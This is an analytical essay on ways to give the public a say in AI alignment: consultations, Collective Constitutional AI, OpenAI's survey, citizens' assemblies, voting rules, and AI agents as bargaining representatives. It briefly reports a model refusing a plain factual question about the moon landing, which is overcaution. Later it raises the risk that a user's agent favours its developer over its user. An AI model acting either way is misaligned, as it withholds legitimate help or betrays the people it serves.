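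The evidence so far suggests that each influence dominates in a different area. Customers largely decide how a model treats its own users. Courts and laws have done most for outsiders with a recognized right, such as copyright owners and children. Developers' convictions matter most where no customer is asking for anything and no law applies, but outsiders are also least able to hold developers to what they wrote in those cases.

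## Ways to give an unorganized public a say in alignment

People who aren't a developer's customers have little influence over its models unless it asks for their views. The cheapest way to ask is an open consultation, to which anyone can reply. Such consultations favour organized groups even if the developer weights every reply equally.

### Who answers an open invitation

Suppose a developer invites a million people to comment on its behaviour document. Two percent belong to an organized group that sends its members a draft reply, and half of them respond, compared with only 1 percent of everyone else.

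| | Organized group | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20,000 | 980,000 |
| Response rate | 50% | 1% |
| Replies | 10,000 | 9,800 |
| Share of all replies | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| Expected places in a random sample of 1,000 | 20 | 980 |

The group makes up 2 percent of the population but supplies about half the replies. Selection by lot, which chooses participants at random so that no group can send its own people, would give it about 2 percent of the places.

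Random invitations alone aren't enough. If the developer invited 100,000 people at random and accepted everyone who replied, the group would again supply 1,000 of the 1,980 volunteers. Organizers therefore usually pay participants and select volunteers so that the final sample matches the population in age, income and similar traits. This selection corrects only for traits the organizers measure, so a sample with the right number of young women may still contain too many campaigners.

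Small samples also miss rare problems. If a model harms one person in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 people has a 90 percent chance of including nobody the model has harmed. An open consultation at least lets the people who were harmed write in.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public participation in AI, asked 1,002 US adults to write principles for a language model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the sample matched the US population by age, gender, income and region. The organizers left out people who had never heard of generative AI, because a pilot without that filter had produced poor data.

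The participants used Polis, a website where people write short statements and vote on one another's. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275.

Polis then sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement:

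score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees).

Suppose two thirds of the participants are in group A and the rest are in group B. If 86 percent of each group agree with a statement, it scores 0.86 × 0.86, or 0.74. If 99 percent of group A and 60 percent of group B agree with a second statement, its overall support is also 86 percent, but it scores 0.59. The researchers' cut-off was 0.723, so only the first statement would have entered the constitution.

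They chose that cut-off to get 95 distinct ideas, the number in the constitution Anthropic was using at the time. Then they trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The two documents shared roughly half their ideas. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

The models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. It was also more willing to answer some factual questions. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why the scientific consensus is that the landing was real, while the model trained on Anthropic's principles refused to answer. Huang and colleagues could not directly measure whether either model followed its constitution, and they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

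*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the method involves "a kind of rule by the majority". The scoring protects a large minority that votes as a bloc, but not a small one. A statement still scores 0.97 if ten people in an opinion group of 350 strongly object to it and everyone else agrees.

The researchers made many of the important choices. They wrote 21 statements to start the voting, merged similar statements and decided which were irrelevant. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because a constitution alone can't give a model the means to do so. But the participants wrote most of the statements, which gave them unusual control over the agenda.

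The participants had no control over what Anthropic did with the results. In March 2024 the company added one principle from the experiment, about respecting disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 it replaced the whole document with *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes "Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behavior". The new document credits several Claude models as contributors and thanks outside reviewers.

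Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, complains that Anthropic's new constitution never mentions the experiment and incorporates none of its lessons. The second complaint is slightly overstated, because Anthropic does ask Claude in the constitution to be even-handed on political subjects, much as the participants wanted. But the participants could have done nothing if Anthropic had decided otherwise.

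### OpenAI's collective alignment survey

OpenAI used a different method in 2025. According to its *Collective alignment* (2025), the company recruited about 1,000 people who could read English, from 19 countries, with roughly a third in the United States. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions earlier pilot studies of a similar size. OpenAI chose prompts on subjects where people often disagree. Participants ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their choices, rather than commenting on the Model Spec directly.

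An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 percent figure may overstate how well the Spec matches people's preferences, because OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on human preference data. The model could therefore have predicted what people like without relying on the Spec.

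Researchers and AI models then looked for patterns in the disagreements and proposed changes to the Spec. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. It was less willing to change rules near the top of the Spec's hierarchy, where customers can't override them. OpenAI never asked the participants whether the proposals matched what they had meant.

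OpenAI chose the survey questions, interpreted the answers and decided what to do about them. Even so, the survey changed the document that guides its commercial models, whereas Anthropic's experiment contributed a single principle. A survey that OpenAI can overrule doesn't give humanity much control over how AI behaves, though the company has described collective alignment as a way to "help keep humanity in control". Such a survey may still help a well-meaning company avoid mistakes.

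### Assemblies and dialogues

A survey usually records what people think before they have had any reason to study the subject. Deliberative methods give people information and time to discuss the subject before asking for their views.

In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India took part in a forum on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for their users. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran it with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. The lab's *People Shaping AI* explains that academics and nonprofits checked the briefing materials, and participants questioned experts and talked in small groups. Participants were happy for agents to do low-risk tasks but wary of medical and financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses if the agent had to get their approval before completing an action.

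The lab announced the forum in *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* as a way to get feedback on questions the industry was already considering, so participants had little chance to raise subjects the companies would rather avoid, such as whether agents should take their jobs. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists the findings but doesn't name any product that Meta changed because of them. Stanford planned another forum for 2026, with more companies.

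The Collective Intelligence Project reached more people through its six Global Dialogues in 2025, which had over 10,000 participants from more than 70 countries. The organization reports in *Democracy and AI* that Meta, Cohere and the British and American AI safety institutes used the results to test their assumptions and plan evaluations, but it doesn't identify a particular change to a model's behaviour. Its funders include Google's charitable arm, and its partners include OpenAI and Anthropic, so campaigning against these companies may be awkward.

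The project also turns people's answers into tests that anyone can run on a model. About 1,000 liberals, moderates and conservatives helped produce 400 prompts and 107 criteria for judging political bias. These tests could give the public slightly more leverage than a report would, because a bad score can embarrass a developer or deter a government buyer.

Assemblies are more likely to change something when the organizer can act on their advice. In March 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry texted 200,000 randomly chosen people, and about 450 of them met online to discuss fraud and false information. They supported stricter duties for online platforms, and that July Taiwan passed a law requiring platforms to verify advertisers. The government was already worried about scam advertisements, so the assembly may have strengthened or sped up the law without being its main cause.

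In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends discussing how their local government should use AI. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. The county can follow this advice because it decides what software its staff use, but it has no control over how Google trains a model.

### How the counting rule affects the result

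Once people have answered, someone has to combine their answers. Social choice theory studies the rules for doing this. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys research that applies the theory to human feedback, including proofs that some standard training methods violate properties a fair voting rule should have.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters. Suppose they are ranking three possible chatbot answers.

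| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Three well-known rules choose three different winners:

- **Borda count** gives an answer two points for each first place and one for each second place. C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20.
- **Instant runoff** eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and transfers its votes. A then beats B by 12 to 11.
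- **Ranked pairs** compares two answers at a time. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8, so the majorities go round in a circle. The rule ignores the narrowest victory, A's over B, which leaves B in first place.

Better mathematics won't remove the problem. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that any rule for ranking three or more options must break at least one of a few reasonable conditions, unless it always follows one person's preferences. One condition is that the order of A and B shouldn't depend on what people think of C. Developers therefore have to give up at least one condition, and they may do so without noticing. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed in 2023 that the usual way of training on ratings behaves much like a Borda count when raters disagree for reasons the data don't record.

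Rules also differ in how they treat a small group with strong feelings. Suppose 70 people slightly prefer answer X, which is worth one point to each of them, while 30 people strongly prefer Y, which is worth five points to each. A majority vote would choose X, but adding up the points would choose Y, by 150 to 70. If the two sides formed separate opinion groups in Anthropic's experiment, both answers would score zero and neither would enter the constitution, so the developer would have to decide the question itself.

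Adding up points works only if people report them honestly. If the 70 each claim that X is worth five points, it wins by 350 to 150. Quadratic voting is meant to discourage this by giving everyone a fixed budget of credits to spend on many issues. One vote on an issue takes one credit, two take four and five take 25, so people have a reason to save their credits for what they care about most.

Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, object that quadratic voting doesn't restrain a majority strongly opposed to equality. An organized group can also exploit it. One person needs 100 credits to cast ten votes, but ten people who cast one vote each need only ten credits in total. Groups that agree to support one another's causes can therefore gain influence with fewer credits.

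### Gaining by misreporting

The example of the 23 voters also shows why coordination makes misreporting more effective. C wins under the Borda count, although nine voters would prefer B. If two of the nine falsely rank C last, C falls to 23 points, A rises to 22, and B wins with 24. But if all nine do the same, A, the answer they like least, wins with 29 points. Misreporting gets them B only if exactly two or three of them do it. An organized group can tell two members to do it, while nine strangers have to guess what the others will do.

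In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that this problem affects every voting rule that chooses one winner from at least three possible winners and doesn't let one voter dictate the result. Under any such rule, someone can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. But they need to know roughly how others will vote, and an organized group can find that out more easily.

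Training on human feedback has a similar weakness. Buening and colleagues proved in 2025 that a single dishonest rater can, in the worst case, push a model arbitrarily far from what would be best for the raters as a group. They also found that a method that never rewards lying can, in the worst case, do k times worse than the best possible model, where k is the number of raters. They proposed a method based on medians that discourages lying and works better as the number of raters grows.

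Medians help because exaggerating usually doesn't move them. Suppose five people say how cautious a model should be on a scale from 0 to 10, and their honest answers are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The mean and the median are both 5. If the last person says 10 instead of 7, the mean rises to 5.6 but the median stays at 5. But someone with a good reason for an extreme view can't move the median either.

Developers can also lower the stakes by not choosing a single winner. Conitzer and colleagues suggest rules that select several answers, which a chatbot could present as a list of views. This would suit a question about the ethics of eating meat, but it wouldn't help a developer decide whether the model should refuse a request, because the model must either comply or not.

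### Consultation without leverage

Even a perfectly fair method of consulting the public produces only advice. A developer can ignore that advice with almost no added consequence, except perhaps some embarrassment if it has published the results. Cohen and Suzor argue that companies can keep awkward subjects off the agenda and then use the consultation to claim public support.

Consultations can still be useful when a concession requires developers to give up little, because they may be happy to make it but not know that people want it. OpenAI's survey fits this pattern, since it led the company to revise some of the Spec's wording but left it in charge of more consequential changes. This suggests that consultation alone will do least for people whose requests require developers to give up a lot, such as illustrators who want payment.

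A developer could promise in advance to obey the result of a public vote. Facebook tried this from 2009, letting users vote on changes to its policies, but the result was binding only if 30 percent of users voted. In December 2012 about 670,000 people voted, and 88 percent of them opposed the company's proposals. Facebook had about a billion users, so a binding result would have required about 300 million votes. The company went ahead with the changes and abolished the voting system.

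Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, blames low turnout and proposes a body that wouldn't depend on turnout. A council of 100 randomly selected Americans would serve for two years, after three months of briefings on AI. It would choose three constitutions from proposals by developers, researchers and members of the public who had collected 100,000 signatures. Developers could decline to adopt any of the three, but they would then be ineligible for federal contracts that require adoption.

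This would put money behind the public's choice. Organized groups would still have an advantage in writing the proposals, because collecting 100,000 signatures is hard for unorganized people. Experts from government and industry would also write the council's training materials. A developer can also survive without federal work, as Anthropic has since its dispute with the Defense Department.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) call for a global citizens' assembly on how fast AI should advance, independent of developers and governments. They argue that developers and the American and Chinese governments would all prefer to slow down together, but each fears that the others will race ahead. Independent evaluators could check whether everyone kept to the agreed pace, while the assembly would act as a witness that all sides could trust.

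The argument depends on what the competitors want. An assembly can reassure a company that would slow down if it trusted its rivals, but it can do much less about one that would rather win the race, because the assembly couldn't fine that company or cut off its computing power.

### A right to contest decisions

Cohen and Suzor think the public also needs ways to challenge a developer's decisions after it has made them. People left out of a consultation could still object, and the developer would have a continuing reason to take them seriously. They identify three requirements: the ability to organize, a separation of powers so that the company doesn't judge complaints against itself, and access to independent information.

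The complaints procedure that the music publishers won from Anthropic is a small example. A public version might let anyone report that a model had revealed private information or broken the rules in its own behaviour document, and an independent body might hear appeals.

A right that people must exercise one by one will mostly help those who have lawyers. Many American states address this problem in electricity regulation by funding an advocate to represent households when a power company asks to raise its rates. California also pays the costs of groups that make a substantial contribution to such cases. Households therefore don't have to organize or raise money to be represented, but nothing similar exists for people affected by a chatbot.

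### The attorneys general and OpenAI's restructuring

Charity law gave the public a representative when OpenAI changed its structure. A charity's beneficiaries are often too numerous and scattered to take it to court, so American states let their attorneys general act for them. OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware charity and has its headquarters in California, so Attorneys General Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California had a say in the restructuring.

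In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to end its nonprofit's control of its business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware examined the plan, and in May 2025 the company said the nonprofit would stay in control, citing its talks with them among its reasons. OpenAI had a lot to lose from a dispute because part of a large investment by SoftBank depended on completing the restructuring by the end of the year.

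Jennings and Bonta agreed in October 2025 not to oppose a revised plan. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors and received a stake of about 26 percent. On safety and security, the directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. The chair of the safety committee, which can halt a model's release, cannot be a director of the company. OpenAI must also tell the attorneys general in advance about significant governance changes.

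These terms are much firmer than anything a consultation has produced, and they protect people who never knew about the negotiations. But the public didn't choose the terms. Those who petitioned the officials included a coalition of California charities, former OpenAI employees and OpenAI's competitor Meta, all of whom had organization or expertise that ordinary users lack.

The terms also leave OpenAI's leaders with a lot of power. When the deal took effect, nearly all of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board, so the company's directors were largely supervising themselves. The deal determines who can halt a release but barely addresses whose values a model should follow. It would also be hard to repeat with other developers. Google, Meta and Anthropic didn't start as charities, so the attorneys general have no similar authority over them.

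### AI agents as representatives

AI may also make it easier for people to organize. In the 2025 essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, argued that personal AI agents could negotiate for people who now find bargaining too difficult or expensive. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who reasoned that people affected by one another's actions could settle their differences by agreement if negotiating took no time, effort or money.

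Suppose a chatbot gives out a private detail about someone. A correction is worth $50 to that person, but getting it would take $200 worth of their time, so they do nothing. If an AI agent could handle the complaint for $5, they would complain. Agents could also make open consultations more representative. If they raised the response rate from 1 to 20 percent among the 980,000 unorganized people in the first example, and from 50 to 100 percent in the organized group, the group's share of the replies would fall from about half to 9 percent. The developer would need a way to check that each reply came from a real person.

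Free riding would be harder to overcome. In the earlier example, 100,000 musicians had each lost $300, and a lawsuit cost $3 million. Their agents could each promise $60 on condition that 50,000 musicians did the same, so nobody would pay unless there was enough money for the suit. But a musician who refused would still collect $300 if enough others paid. Agents that agreed on a minimum price for licences could also break the antitrust rules that already restrict freelancers.

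A record company can afford a better AI agent than a session guitarist can. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues had language models negotiate with one another over consumer goods and found that the choice of model significantly affected the deal each side got. Organized groups would therefore probably win more of the negotiations. Unorganized people could still gain overall, because many of them now never negotiate at all, while a company with a legal department already does.

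A more serious concern is whether the agent would act in its user's interest. If someone's agent runs on an OpenAI model, OpenAI has some control over how hard it bargains with OpenAI. The Collective Intelligence Project wants agents to follow fiduciary rules, which would require them to put the user's interests first. It has also begun testing how accurately models represent the views of different social groups. Users could check the agent themselves, and participants in the Stanford forum wanted to approve its important actions, but the agent saves people less time if they have to check more of its decisions.

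### Why developers keep the final decision

OpenAI's explanation is that participants judged individual answers without seeing their wider effects. Someone may reasonably like a persuasive political message that a chatbot wrote for them, but the company has to consider what would happen if a campaign ordered ten million such messages. It also has to consider whether a model can reliably apply a proposed rule, and unlike the survey participants, it can face lawsuits if the rule causes harm.

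Public answers can also be hard to turn into rules. In the Global Dialogues, 58 percent of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives, but it would be absurd for a developer to treat this as permission to replace those representatives. People in different countries also want different things, so a developer that obeyed an American assembly would be imposing the assembly's decisions on users in Kenya and India.

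Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that combining many people's views was easier when the constitution was a list of dos and don'ts, because a constitution made of broad principles needs to be coherent. Amodei said he could imagine elected governments writing a section that every model had to follow, but he called this too rigid and said the legislative process was too slow to try it today.

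The need for speed is a good reason for a developer to decide alone how to respond to a newly discovered danger, but a weaker reason to exclude the public from decisions about basic principles. Anthropic published one constitution in May 2023 and its replacement in January 2026, which left ample time for an assembly to meet.

The safety argument supports letting a developer veto a dangerous proposal, but many disputed questions, such as how bluntly a chatbot should criticize a conspiracy theory, involve little danger either way. A developer could publish a list of such questions and promise both to follow a randomly selected assembly's decisions on them and to explain any veto publicly. None of the consultations by Anthropic, OpenAI or Stanford's corporate partners included such a promise.
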